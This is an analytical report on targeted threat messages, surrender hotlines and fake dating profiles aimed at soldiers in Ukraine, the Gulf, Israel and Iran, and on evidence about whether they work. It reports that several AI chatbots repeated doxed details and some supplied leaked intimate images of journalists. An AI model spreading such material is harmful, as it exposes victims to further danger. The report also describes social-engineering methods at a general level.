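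A call to a Belarusian soldier, Sergey Marchuk, was much more personal. Belarus had let Russia use its territory but had not sent in its own army, and Marchuk was near the border. The caller asked for him by name, checked that he was in the military, and warned that everyone who invaded would be killed. When Marchuk asked how the caller had found him, the caller said that Ukraine had a database of Belarusian soldiers and added, "we know everything about you". The caller then softened his tone, saying that he had friends and relatives in Belarus and did not want to fight Belarusians.

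A Ukrainian source told New Lines that the messages to Belarusians were generally "nicer" than those to Russians. The difference makes sense, because Belarusian soldiers could still stay out of the war. The specialists told Russians already in Ukraine that they could surrender to the Ukrainian army, territorial defence units, police or security service after throwing away their weapons and raising their hands or a white flag. At least two of the Russians replied with obscenities. New Lines could not establish how the messages affected rank-and-file Belarusian soldiers.

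### Threats with a name, tax number and address

In June 2022, Ukraine's Interior Ministry warned of a comparable campaign in which Russian intelligence was sending threats to soldiers' private numbers by ordinary text, Telegram, Viber, Signal and WhatsApp (LB.ua, *Russia sends texts with threats to Ukrainian servicemen*, 2022). The senders told soldiers to break their oath, lay down their arms, surrender or change sides.

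Ukrainian military intelligence gave the fullest description of the messages, reported by Tolub and by Sheredeha, in *Russian intelligence services are sending threats to the Ukrainian military*. The messages included the soldier's first name and surname, tax identification number and registered address, and sometimes the number and identities of family members. The senders claimed to know the soldier's exact location and threatened missile strikes on the family home if the soldier stayed in the service.

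These messages are fully personalized, unlike the Donbas texts. A simulator could not have supplied the tax numbers, and Ukrainian intelligence did not explain where the Russians got them. The tax numbers and registered addresses more likely came from stolen government or company files than from social media, since few people post either online.

Ukrainian military intelligence said much of the information was out of date because soldiers had moved house, changed units or left the military. It also described the threats as "not supported by any specific actions". If so, the Russians were making the kind of empty threat that the US Department of the Army tells its own teams to avoid. But the agency had good reason to reassure Ukrainian troops, and an old address could still be dangerous if the soldier's parents lived there.

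All three reports rely on Ukrainian government statements. Military intelligence called the messages massive in scale but did not say how many people received them. Outsiders would also find these threats harder to collect than the Donbas texts, which were identical for many recipients. A soldier has reason not to publish a message that contains his tax number and address.

### Mass texts before the Kharkiv offensive

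Mass texts continued alongside personalized threats. In 2024 a Ukrainian security official told Reuters that Russian forces often sent large numbers of texts from devices carried by Orlan-10 drones, which could fly dozens of kilometres beyond the front. Russia was then preparing an offensive towards Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, which began on 10 May.

The texts were part of a larger campaign. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, counted about 200 social media posts a day in March that it classed as disinformation about the war, and the average rose to more than 2,500 a day when the offensive began. Some of the material appeared both on social media and in private messages. In April, false evacuation maps circulated on Facebook at about the same time as Kharkiv's regional police chief, Volodymyr Tymoshko, received another on Telegram. A person who doubted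 a private message might have been more likely to believe it after seeing something similar in public.

Reuters quotes only messages aimed at civilians. One, carrying the logo of Ukraine's emergency service, urged people to leave Kharkiv by 22 April because the Russians might surround it. Tymoshko knew it was false because he would have been among the first to hear of a real evacuation. The evidence that soldiers were also targeted is less specific. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, said his company had seen Russian targeting "all the way down to the Ukrainian soldiers in the trenches".

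Andriy Kovalenko, who headed the centre, said microtargeting was making Russian campaigns harder to track. His staff could count public posts, but they normally learned of a message sent to one phone only if the recipient reported it.

### How "I Want to Live" works

Ukraine also runs "I Want to Live", a government service for Russian servicemen who want to surrender, who usually make the first contact. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukrainian military intelligence launched it in September 2022. The Coordination Headquarters on the Treatment of Prisoners of War is responsible for the service, according to I Want to Live's *About the project*. Leaflets that Ukrainian forces drop on Russian positions list its hotline, website, and Telegram and WhatsApp contacts.

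A soldier can write to a chatbot on Telegram, call the hotline or use another messaging app. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the project's staff advise Russians who have not yet left for the front to buy a basic flip phone and hide it, so that they can call from the front without a smartphone. Staff identify the soldier, confirm that he really wants to surrender and arrange how he will cross. They may send special units to fetch him.

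Sometimes a drone guides the soldier. Командиры Провала's *«Хочу жить»*, a September 2026 article from a little-known Russian-language site, describes the procedure. The soldier receives a time and place to meet a quadcopter. After showing the operator that he intends to surrender, he follows the drone, which tilts and turns to indicate the way. If he can't contact the project first, the instructions on its website are to approach the nearest Ukrainian position unarmed, with his hands raised, and follow orders.

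The project promises treatment under the Geneva Conventions, three meals a day, medical care and contact with family. A prisoner can return to Russia in an exchange or seek asylum in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe. The project also promises secrecy. Vitalii Matviienko, its spokesman, writes that official papers will show the soldier as captured in combat or against his will, so that his family will keep receiving Russian state payments (Matviienko, in *How Russian Soldiers Can Surrender and Actually Survive*). Secrecy matters because six days after the project opened, Russia made voluntary surrender a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

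Requests to the project came in at a fairly even rate for two years and then seem to have slowed. Ukrinform's *I Want to Live project for Russians ready to surrender* reports 9,836 applications after six months, and its *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* reports 40,157 inquiries after two years. By mid-2025 Matviienko was claiming more than 47,000 applications, which would mean that they had arrived at about half the earlier monthly rate since the two-year mark. He also claimed over 400 completed surrenders, fewer than one per hundred applications. Relatives and men who have not yet reached the front also contact the project, so not every application comes from a soldier in a position to cross. Its website refers to "several thousand" voluntary surrenders, which presumably includes soldiers who surrendered without its help. All of these numbers come from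 the project itself.

Russia's state communications regulator repeatedly tried to block the website. CEPA reports that in February 2026 the Kremlin also stopped the military from using popular social media, including Telegram. The ban's apparent aim was to shut out alternative news and chat apps in general, but it must also have made the surrender chatbot harder to use from the front.

The project still reported new surrenders that year. A Russian infantryman in the city of Kupiansk wrote to the chatbot after about six months without rotation or supplies. Gwara Media reported in February that he had joined the army to have his criminal record cleared and his debts written off. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk*, Ukrainian reconnaissance troops brought out three men, and Russian units fired on them as they left. In June the project announced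 its first surrender by a citizen of a Central Asian country, a migrant worker from Tajikistan who had ended up at the front after being detained in Russia (Азаттык Азия's *«Хочу жить»*).

A sister project, "I Want to Find", takes requests from people looking for missing Russian soldiers. In 2026 more than 15 percent of these requests concerned men under 25, up from 8.5 percent for men aged 18 to 24 in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026). The service meets a real need, and it also puts the Ukrainian state in contact with Russian military families, who approach it voluntarily.

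### Russian surrender messages and fake dating profiles

Russia, too, uses phones to ask for surrenders. Lenta.ru's *Украинский солдат сдался в плен после нескольких сообщений на телефон* (2026) reported on 26 November that a captured Ukrainian soldier, Vladimir Yankov, had decided to surrender after receiving a mass-mailed message on his phone urging him to do so. The story came from TASS, Russia's state news agency. A prisoner speaking to his captors' media may not be free to give any other explanation, so the report is better evidence that Russia wants credit for such messages than evidence that the messages work.

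Russian intelligence also approaches the families of Ukrainian prisoners. According to the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), it offers to treat the prisoners well and put them on an exchange list if their relatives carry out tasks for it. The SSU says that cooperating affects neither.

The most closely targeted operations in the war begin on dating sites and in chat rooms. The SSU (2026) reports that Russian agents use fake accounts to offer soldiers intimate relationships, then invite them to a chosen place and try to kill them there, most often with a bomb but also with poison. By its own count, the SSU prevented more than 50 such attempts in 2026, a figure that excludes any that succeeded. The Ukrainian police investigation into 22 deaths involving contacts on Telegram suggests that some did.

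In one case, an agent sent a soldier a bottle containing a lethal dose of methadone and suggested that he drink it during a video call. The SSU intercepted the parcel. In another, a soldier went to an industrial part of Zaporizhzhia in January 2026 to meet a girl from a dating site. A man in a balaclava attacked him from behind and stabbed him six times. The SSU detained the attacker and identified a woman who it says wrote to the soldier from the fake account on instructions from Russia's FSB security service. The operation against this one soldier therefore took at least two people.

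## What has been sent to American, Israeli and Iranian forces?

On Monday 27 April 2026, US service members in Bahrain began receiving death threats on WhatsApp from Handala Hack Team, a group that the US government calls a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. The group included no personal details in the threats and asked for almost nothing. Earlier operations against American military wives, Israeli soldiers and Iranian generals were more closely targeted, and in some of them the senders demanded much more.

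### The WhatsApp threats in Bahrain

The messages went to the personal phones of people at Naval Support Activity Bahrain, the headquarters of American naval forces in the region. Other outlets quoted a line about "missile units", but HSToday's *U.S. Troops in Bahrain Targeted by Iran-Linked Hacker Group*, which draws on reporting by Stars and Stripes, prints a longer version. The senders also claimed to be watching the recipients' every move, threatened them with Shahed drones and Kheibar and Ghadeer missiles, and blamed them for the deaths of schoolchildren at Minab, in southern Iran. They ended, "We suggest you call your families now and say your final goodbyes."

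The messages seemed to come from a Bahraini number tied to a local business. The senders may have spoofed the number or hijacked its WhatsApp account. Hijacking is more likely, because WhatsApp makes users confirm their number with a code. A local number would have looked less suspicious than an Iranian one to someone living in Bahrain.

Each message linked to Handala's website. The Navy Secretary had warned sailors about malicious links earlier that month, but this link may have been mainly for publicity. DomainTools (2026), a company that tracks internet infrastructure, had examined Handala's sites two weeks before and found simple pages with no malware.

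People in Israel received similar messages on the same day, so the senders seem to have been adapting a common text. They suggested only that the Americans phone home, which would have spread the fear to their families. They did not tell the Americans to desert, disobey orders or even reply.

The Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) and the FBI are investigating. An NCIS spokesman told Rempfer that the threat had reached marines and sailors "affiliated with prior or current service" in the Gulf. Some recipients may therefore have already left the region, which would be consistent with the senders using an old list. The spokesman would not say how many people received the message, and no reliable figure has been published elsewhere.

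### The list of 2,379 marines

The next day Handala published what it said were the names and phone numbers of 2,379 US marines stationed around the Gulf. That figure is the number of entries on the list, not of people who received a threat. The group called the list a sample from a collection covering tens of thousands of personnel, and claimed to know their home addresses, families, daily commutes, shopping habits and how they spent their evenings.

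Straight Arrow, an American news site, checked the list and found many invalid entries, with incomplete phone numbers or what looked like military contract numbers in place of names. Its reporters called two dozen numbers and mostly reached automated voicemail, but in three cases the name on the voicemail matched the name on the list. One person who answered confirmed their name, then hung up when told about the leak. Another offered to put the reporters in touch with a Navy public affairs officer.

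A voicemail greeting without a name doesn't show that an entry is wrong, so more entries may be correct than the three matches out of about 24 suggest. The Wall Street Journal also reported early signs that at least some of the information was authentic, according to Raw Story's *Thousands of US service members targeted in suspected Iranian cyberattack*. The list evidently mixed real and useless entries.

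Nobody has publicly established where the list came from. The contract numbers may mean that part of it was copied from an administrative or contractor's file. The hackers may not have needed to break into anything, since the Duke University team had bought similar lists from data brokers. There is no public evidence that the larger collection exists. If Handala knew the marines' addresses and commutes, it is odd that the group left those details out of messages meant to frighten people.

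Handala carries out real attacks, but it also exaggerates. In March 2026 it published more than 300 emails from FBI director Kash Patel's personal account, and the FBI confirmed the breach. That month it also attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment company. SecurityWeek's *Iranian Cyber Group Handala Targets US Troops in Bahrain* reports that Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, but Straight Arrow puts the damage at tens of thousands of computers and phones.

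In November the group told Reuters that it had sent bomb threats to "prisons across the United States". Vicens (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails*, confirmed that the threat had appeared on inmates' tablets in three county jails, in Texas, Oklahoma and Iowa. As in Bahrain, the hackers reached people directly on devices they used to talk to their families.

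### Handala's earlier threats to Israelis

Handala had already exposed and threatened Israelis. On 6 March 2026, a week into the war, it posted the names and confidential data of people it said worked for the Israeli military, and told its readers to "respond" to them. It also boasted that an iPhone 12 Pro Max offered no protection and that Handala knew the owner's exact location. By 9 March it had published the names and sensitive details of about 190 people linked to the Israeli military or government. It told these people that it was monitoring them, knew where they lived and would soon make them face consequences.

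These threats contained more personal information than the ones sent to Bahrain, though Handala posted them on websites instead of sending them to their targets. The Justice Department described them on 19 March, so the US government knew about the method more than a month before the group used it on American troops.

In September the Handala hacker group claimed to have broken into the phones of hundreds of people connected with Israel's security services and photographed them with their own front cameras. Press TV reported the claim in *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its report publicizes the claim but does little to support it.

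### The link to Iran's intelligence ministry

Handala appeared on Telegram on 18 December 2023, soon after the war in Gaza began. It is named after a famous Palestinian cartoon of a refugee boy and presents itself as a group of independent activists.

The Justice Department rejected that account when it seized four websites in March 2026, two of them with Handala's name in the address. It said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled all four. The FBI had linked the sites through shared leak pages, ranges of Iranian internet addresses and a common method of stealing or destroying data and then publicising the attack under an activist name. One of the other sites had been used to claim responsibility for thefts from the Albanian government in 2022, more than a year before Handala existed.

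DomainTools reached the same conclusion with high confidence. It found that Handala and two older names, Homeland Justice and Karma, used overlapping infrastructure, similar language and the same sequence of intrusion, theft and publication. Its finding is not fully independent, because the company drew partly on US government reports.

Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) also attributes the group to the ministry and connects it to people offering money for violence. On 21 April, Handala advertised a Telegram bot for a network that recruits people to spy on and attack Israeli and American targets. On 26 April, the day before the threats in Bahrain, an associated group calling itself the Handala Popular Resistance Front claimed to have burned the car of an officer in Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. If the claim is true, a threat signed "Handala"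 now carried a risk of physical attack, at least in Israel.

There is still some doubt about how closely the ministry directs the group, and Rempfer notes that there may be no direct chain of command. The published evidence covers websites and online accounts, but not the WhatsApp account used in Bahrain. Somebody else could easily have copied the Handala signature and web link in the messages, so the better evidence is that the group claimed the messages on its own Telegram channels and published the list a day later.

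### Threats to military families in 2026

American families have described much more personal threats. Jowers (2026), in *‘Scary and silencing’*, reported that troops, spouses and children had been identified in threats sent by email, social media and text. The source was Sarah Streyder, who is married to a member of the US Space Force stationed overseas and directs the Secure Families Initiative, a nonprofit that organises military families as voters and advocates.

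Streyder said the threats began a few weeks after the first American strikes on Iran and had reached families in at least the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps. They included people's names, home addresses, schools and current temporary locations. Some seemed to be aimed at anyone who had served in the region. Others were "hyper personal" and referred to a service member's suspected part in specific operations.

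She believed the senders were connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that is separate from the intelligence ministry. She also said members of the Guards had gone to hotels in a Gulf country and asked about Americans staying there, so the Americans had to keep moving. If this is right, someone was combining messages with a physical search, and a family that was sent a message containing its own temporary address had good reason to be afraid.

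But all of this comes from one advocacy group. The recipients would not speak to Military Times, citing safety and fear of retaliation, and the Pentagon and US Central Command did not immediately respond to its questions. No message has been published, and Streyder did not explain how she or the families linked the senders to the Guards. The account is plausible, since NCIS has confirmed threats to troops in the same period and the Navy has warned of threats to families, but the personal details and the hotel visits are unconfirmed.

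Streyder said the threats had made families less willing to talk about their lives. The senders may have wanted this, and it also makes the campaign harder to document.

A smaller precedent came in January 2020, when the U.S. Army's 82nd Airborne Division warned the families of paratroopers it had sent to the Middle East about "menacing" messages on social media, according to Task & Purpose's *Families of deployed 82nd Airborne soldiers warned about social media use*.

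### The "CyberCaliphate" and five military wives

On 10 February 2015, Angela Ricketts, an Army wife and author, was at home in Colorado when she received a Facebook message on her iPhone that began "Dear Angela!" and wished her a "Bloody Valentine's Day!" The senders, who called themselves the CyberCaliphate and claimed to belong to Islamic State, said they knew everything about her, her husband and her children, and were "much closer than you can even imagine". Four other military wives received threats that morning. At least one wife fled her home, according to a U.S. Senate letter.

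More than three years later, Associated Press' *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers* presented evidence that the senders were Russian. It attributed the threats to Fancy Bear, also called APT28, the group that broke into the Democratic Party's emails before the 2016 US election. According to Task & Purpose's *Russians Posed As ISIS To Threaten Military Spouses, Army Family Readiness Group*, the evidence included a list of 4,700 Gmail addresses that the hackers had targeted, which the security company Secureworks had given to the AP. Ron Wyden and Cory Gardner, the senators who wrote the letter, said that the claims, "if substantiated", could be the first public evidence of an influence operation aimed specifically at American military families.

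The senders made no demand. The five women were among the most outspoken in the military community, and Ricketts came to think the senders had chosen them for that reason. She told Satter that the wives had helped the hackers by panicking, and that the media had helped too. On this reading, the hackers used the women to get the attention of a much larger audience, which spent days reading about the long reach of Islamic State.

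The case shows why the signature on a threat should not be taken as proof of who sent it. For three years the public had little reason to doubt that jihadists had sent these threats, which made people fear the wrong enemy.

A sender needs little information to seem to know a lot about a recipient. The CyberCaliphate, Handala and the Ukrainian who phoned the Belarusian soldier Sergey Marchuk all told recipients that they knew everything about them or had fully identified them. Recipients can't check this claim, and a correct first name or a working phone number may be enough to make it believable.

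### Hamas's fake dating profiles

Israel's military has accused Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that took control of Gaza in 2007, of repeatedly posing as women online to get spyware onto soldiers' phones. This is more espionage than influence, because Hamas wanted access to the phones. But the operators first had to win soldiers' trust, through conversations that could be much longer than a threatening message.

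In January 2017 Israeli officials said that Hamas had found soldiers on Facebook, sent them photographs of real women and persuaded them to install a chat app. According to the German broadcaster DW, an official told reporters that dozens of soldiers, mainly of low rank, had fallen for it. He thought Hamas wanted information on army manoeuvres and weapons around Gaza, and said the damage had been minimal.

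By July 2018, Hamas operators had approached hundreds of Israeli soldiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hamas Uses Fake Dating Apps to Infiltrate Israeli Military* describes how the operators got to know soldiers on WhatsApp, then sent them a link to a dating app such as GlanceLove or to Golden Cup, an app that showed World Cup scores. The football app gave the operators something to offer soldiers who were not looking for a date.

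Hamas's operators were more careful in the campaign that Israel announced in February 2020. They edited the profile photographs so that a reverse-image search would not find the originals. They covered for their weak Hebrew with slang and popular hashtags, Israel Hayom (2020) reported. Some of the six invented women had names such as Sarah Orlova and Maria Jacobova, which might have led soldiers to attribute odd phrasing to a Russian-speaking background. Once a soldier installed one of the apps, the operators could control the phone's camera and microphone and read its location, contacts and texts, according to The National. They infected dozens of phones, although an Israeli military spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Conricus, said there had been no significant breach of information (Security Affairs' *IDF soldiers tricked into installing malicious apps by Hamas operatives*).

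In July 2022 the Israeli military announced another attempt. Fake accounts started chats about anything from football to dating, then offered a "puzzle game" that contained a virus, as JNS's *Hamas Attempts to Hack IDF Soldiers’ Phones* (2022) reported.

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from the Israeli military, which had reasons both to alarm its soldiers and to play down its losses. DW's *Israel accuses Hamas of hacking World Cup app* (2018) reports that the military did not disclose how it knew Hamas was responsible, and that Hamas declined to comment. Still, the basic account is easier to believe because Israel admitted that its soldiers had been fooled.

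### Israeli calls to Iranian commanders

Israel opened a 12-day war against Iran on 13 June 2025 by killing several of the country's most senior commanders. Later that month the Washington Post reported that Israeli intelligence operatives had contacted other senior Iranians and threatened to kill them. The newspaper's sources estimated that the operatives had reached more than 20 people.

The Post obtained a recording of one call, in which a Persian speaker told a senior general that he had 12 hours to escape with his wife and child. The caller also told him to record a video renouncing the Iranian government and send it over Telegram. The Post could not establish whether the general made the video.

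The method resembles the anonymous calls that urged the Iraqi general Abdul Qassab to defect in 2003. But the Israeli caller was in a far stronger position, because Israel had just shown that it could find and kill generals. Handala had no such proof for the marines. Iran had hit American bases, but nobody had shown that it could target a particular person on the list with a missile.

The Post relied on unnamed people familiar with the operation, who may have wanted other Iranian officials to hear the recording. The report is good evidence that the call took place but weaker evidence of the campaign's size.

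### How the operations compare

The senders who used the fewest personal facts also tended to ask for the least. A sender who only wants to frighten people can threaten strangers, but a caller who wants a general to change sides, or a fake girlfriend who wants a soldier to install an app, has to deal with one person at a time.

| Operation | People contacted | Personal facts used | What the sender wanted done |
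|---|---|---|---|
| Handala, April 2026 | US sailors and marines with past or current service in the Gulf | Phone number | A farewell call to the family |
| Threats described by Streyder, 2026 | US troops and their families | Names, home addresses, schools, temporary locations, suspected role in operations | Not reported |
| CyberCaliphate, 2015 | Five US military wives | First name, marriage to a soldier | Nothing stated |
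| Hamas profiles, 2017 to 2022 | Hundreds of Israeli soldiers | Facebook profile, interest in dating or football | Install an app |
| Israeli calls, June 2025 | More than 20 senior Iranians, by one estimate | Identity, position and, in the recorded call, family | Flee, and renounce the government on video |

None of the published accounts shows that the senders used generative AI. Handala could have written its message to Bahrain by hand and copied it to every number. The CyberCaliphate threats and all four Hamas campaigns came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The threats that Streyder described are the most likely to have involved AI, because each one was tailored to a particular family. But a person with a list of names and addresses could have done that too, and no outsider has been able to examine the texts.

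AI chatbots did repeat material from an earlier Handala leak. In July 2025 the hackers published identity documents and intimate pictures of journalists at Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based outside Iran. RRM Canada, the Canadian government's disinformation monitoring unit, then asked six chatbots about the leak, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All six named the people affected and described what had leaked, and some supplied the images, according to the unit's report, *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots*. Chatbots could repeat the list of marines in the same way, although there is no public record of anyone testing this.

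## Do these operations change what soldiers do?

Some of these operations have clearly changed what individual soldiers did, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often they work. The effect is easiest to judge with lures. Without the messages, the Israeli soldiers who installed Hamas's fake dating apps would have had no reason to do so, and the Ukrainian who went to an industrial part of Zaporizhzhia to meet a girl from a dating site would have had no reason to go there. Effects on surrender are much harder to judge, because soldiers also surrender when they are hungry, wounded or surrounded.

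### The NATO experiment of 2018

In 2018, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence ran what is still the most detailed test on soldiers, targeting its own side with fake Facebook pages and groups. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) reported the results before today's language models existed, so people presumably wrote the messages.

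The researchers joined the red team, the group that plays the enemy, in a real military exercise. They spent three to four weeks planning, setting up accounts, studying what was already online and drafting messages. They wanted to find out how much they could learn about the participants, and whether they could get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties.

Facebook's "suggested friends" feature let the team map whole units and battalions after identifying a single member. Some soldiers had hidden their employer from their profiles, but because of a flaw, Facebook's search still listed them as members of the armed forces. Instagram gave the most up-to-date information, while Twitter gave nothing useful. The team identified all the members of certain units and the exact locations of several battalions. It also located individual participants to within about a kilometre, including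 soldiers in units that the mission depended on.

The researchers got more information by talking to soldiers than by reading their profiles. They obtained phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from every participant they targeted with social engineering (tricking people into revealing information).

Their fake accounts had mixed fortunes:

| Fake account or page | How long it lasted | Reason for closure |
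|---|---|---|
| Pages sharing news about the exercise | Two weeks | Someone reported them to Facebook |
| Pages copying the official armed forces page | One to two hours | They broke Facebook's terms |
| Closed groups | Never suspended | None |
| One profile of an invented person | Never suspended | None |
| Four profiles copying real members of the armed forces | Two lasted two hours and one lasted a day; the fourth was never suspended | Reports to Facebook, and suspicious activity that Facebook detected |

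Most copies of real people and pages disappeared quickly, perhaps because somebody knew the original. The armed forces reported several of the fakes and once circulated a warning. When Facebook shut down the news pages, the researchers lost the audience they had paid to attract. But the closed groups, where they could question soldiers, survived. One invented profile is too few to show that such profiles usually survive.

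There is less evidence on behaviour. Bay and Biteniece write that the personal information they found enabled them to "instil undesirable behaviour during the exercise". They withheld the exact methods, and how well each one worked, for operational security.

*Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020), a later report by the same centre, states that the team identified "more than 150" soldiers with an advertising budget of about $60. Press reports using these figures say the team identified 150 soldiers for $60, but the full cost was higher because it also included the staff's wages for several weeks of work.

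The Economist's *Preparing for conflicts by cyber-means* (2019) says the exercise was Latvia's largest ever, held in August 2018 with more than 10,000 people, and that the researchers could identify about 10 percent of them. That would be about 1,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with "more than 150" unless the two figures measure different things.

Accounts also differ on how many soldiers did what the researchers wanted. Bay and colleagues say that "individual soldiers" left their positions against orders, while The Economist mentions one soldier. VOA's *Russian State Media Mocks NATO for 'Catfishing' Troops* says at least two left their posts to meet a woman who existed only as a Tinder profile, but gives no source for the number. Neither of the centre's reports says how many soldiers acted or how many ignored a message.

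The experiment also had no control group of similar soldiers who received no messages. This hardly matters for the Tinder story, since a soldier who leaves his post to meet an invented woman would not have gone without her. But the experiment can't show how often such a message works, or how often soldiers on that exercise left their posts without one.

It is also a poor guide to how threats affect soldiers under fire. A bored soldier who slips away from an exercise to go on a date risks a reprimand, whereas one who leaves the front might be shot by either side, though he would also have much stronger reasons to want to leave.

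### How many Russians surrendered through "I Want to Live"?

The largest set of field figures comes from "I Want to Live", the Ukrainian surrender service that Russian soldiers can reach by chatbot or hotline. It reports far more contacts than surrenders, and the two are easily confused. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 10,000 Russians have contacted surrender hotline in 6 months* (2023) originally reported that nearly 10,000 soldiers had surrendered, and now carries a correction.

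Shekina (2023), in *Ukrainian Intelligence conducts 21 operations across frontline, retrieving surrendered Russian soldiers*, reports 25,000 applications in the first full year. Ukrinform's *Over 200 Russian soldiers surrender to Ukraine* gives 216 surrenders over the same period. That is about nine surrenders for every thousand applications. The ratio was almost the same for the roughly 400 surrenders that the project's spokesman, Vitalii Matviienko, claimed by mid-2025.

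The project also said after its first year that more than a thousand servicemen were waiting to cross. If it had brought them all over, its total would have passed 1,200, three times the total Matviienko claimed nearly two years later. Some of these men may have died, changed their minds or been unable to get away from their units. Others may have surrendered without the project's help.

The surrenders came slowly. According to UNN's *More than 220 Russian servicemen surrendered by calling the hotline*, about three soldiers a week had surrendered since the first success. Ukrinform reported that the project said in September 2024 it was bringing soldiers across every two days on average. That would be at least three or four a week, but the totals for the end of the first year and for mid-2025 imply only about two a week between those dates.

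ArmyInform's *On average, 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (2025) reports that Ukraine had taken more than 10,000 Russian prisoners by the end of 2025. The about 400 men who completed a surrender through the project would be about 4 percent of them. Although the headline refers to surrender, the article's figures also include men whom Ukrainian troops captured in combat.

The service could have influenced more soldiers than it brought across, since someone might read its instructions and then surrender at the nearest Ukrainian trench. Its website had 14 million visitors in the first six months and 48 million visits by the end of the first year. But by October 2026, three years later, the total was only "over 50 million", according to 24 Канал's *У 2026 році Україна щомісяця бере в полон у середньому на 107* (2026). The organisers may not have counted consistently, and Russia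 kept blocking the site. Still, traffic seems to have fallen sharply after the first year, while the number of prisoners rose every year. ArmyInform reports that Ukraine took more prisoners in 2025, before the year had ended, than in 2022 and 2023 combined. Website visits therefore can't explain much of the rise.

The fighting better explains the number of prisoners. Ukraine took 350 a week in August 2024, four to six times the usual rate, in the month its troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and overran thinly held positions. According to 24 Канал, the headquarters that runs "I Want to Live" named Ukrainian front-line soldiers as the main reason for the high number of prisoners. The headquarters also mentioned cash bonuses for captures as an extra incentive and credited the project with an important role.

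### Why a surrender after a message proves little

A soldier who surrenders the day after reading a message urging him to do so may have decided before he read it. This is especially likely with a hotline, since he has to make the first contact. Matviienko said that most requests came from soldiers or mobilised men who had already made their decision, according to Espreso's *Number of Russian soldiers surrendered under I Want to Live program revealed*. The service may have given these men a safe way to surrender, which is valuable but is not persuasion. Without it, some would probably have surrendered anyway, and others would have died trying or stayed where they were.

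Timing can also make messages seem more effective than they are. Senders have good reason to target troops who are already surrounded or short of food, and such troops surrender more often whether or not anyone writes to them. The infantryman in Kupiansk who contacted the chatbot had gone months without supplies. He might have decided to surrender because he was hungry and exhausted, and used the chatbot only as a way to do it.

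Prisoners' own accounts may also be unreliable. Vladimir Yankov credited his surrender to a message on his phone, but he was speaking to his captors' media. Even prisoners under no pressure may rather say they were persuaded than admit they were frightened. Claims that a deepfake caused soldiers to surrender need the same scrutiny. Evidence would have to show that the soldiers saw the fake before they surrendered, believed it, and would otherwise have kept fighting.

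Research on leaflets had these problems decades ago. After the 1991 Gulf War, US Special Operations Command reported that 98 percent of the Iraqi prisoners in its survey had seen a leaflet, and that 70 percent said leaflets had influenced their decision to surrender. The 70 percent figure is weak evidence because it comes from men in American custody after weeks of bombing. If almost all the prisoners had seen a leaflet, there was also hardly anyone to compare them with, and the survey did not cover soldiers who read a leaflet and went on fighting.

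A useful comparison needs two groups of soldiers in similar circumstances, only one of which gets the message. If 20 in every thousand surrender in the group that gets it and 15 in every thousand surrender in the other, the message accounts for about five of every 20 surrenders in the first group. Ideally, the sender would choose the groups at random, so that the message did not go mainly to units already in trouble.

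Even an army willing to test a message by sending it to one group of enemy soldiers and withholding it from another would find the experiment difficult. Because surrender is rare, the groups would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 soldiers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a message that doubled surrenders from 1 percent to 2 percent. Soldiers also forward messages and talk, so the second group would soon hear about the message. And a commander who believes that a message saves his own soldiers' lives will not want to withhold it from half the enemy.

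Sometimes geography provides the comparison instead. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) studied broadcasts urging members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to defect. Hills block FM radio more or less at random, so the study could compare places with better and worse reception. It found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths. This is much stronger evidence than a count of defectors, and it shows that messages can change what fighters do. But the rebels lived in small, scattered bands in the bush, many had been abducted as children, and the broadcasts were public, not private messages to named people. The uneven reach of a cell-site simulator might allow a similar study of texts, if an army published where and when it had sent them.

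### Shils and Janowitz on the small group

The best-known explanation of why propaganda fails on soldiers comes from Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two American sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), they drew heavily on prisoner interrogations to ask why German troops kept fighting when the war was plainly lost.

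Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued in 1948 that the ordinary German soldier in World War II fought mainly for his primary group, the few men he lived with every day. The group gave him affection, esteem and protection, and he did not want to let it down. Allied leaflets attacking Hitler or Germany's war aims therefore had little effect, because most men were not fighting for political reasons. A minority of convinced Nazis, often junior officers and sergeants, strengthened the resolve of the groups around them.

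Shils and Janowitz thought soldiers became open to persuasion once their group broke up, which could happen when the men were cut off from each other, lost their leaders or ran out of supplies. Even then, practical messages about how to surrender safely and how the Allies would treat prisoners worked best. Men who had never fitted into their group were the most likely to desert.

"I Want to Live" takes a similar approach, giving soldiers instructions for crossing and promising them three meals a day. The texts in the Donbas about officers abandoning their men were meant to break up the group itself by destroying trust within it.

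The make-up of the prisoner population is also consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. According to ArmyInform, 40 percent of Russian prisoners had criminal records, 24 percent reported coercion or deception, and nearly 7 percent were foreigners, a share that had reached 10 percent by October 2026. Such men may well have weaker ties to the soldiers around them. But Russia has recruited many convicts and foreigners and often sends them into dangerous assaults, so these figures don't show that they surrender more readily. To judge that, one would need to know their share of the troops at the front.

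### Objections to the theory

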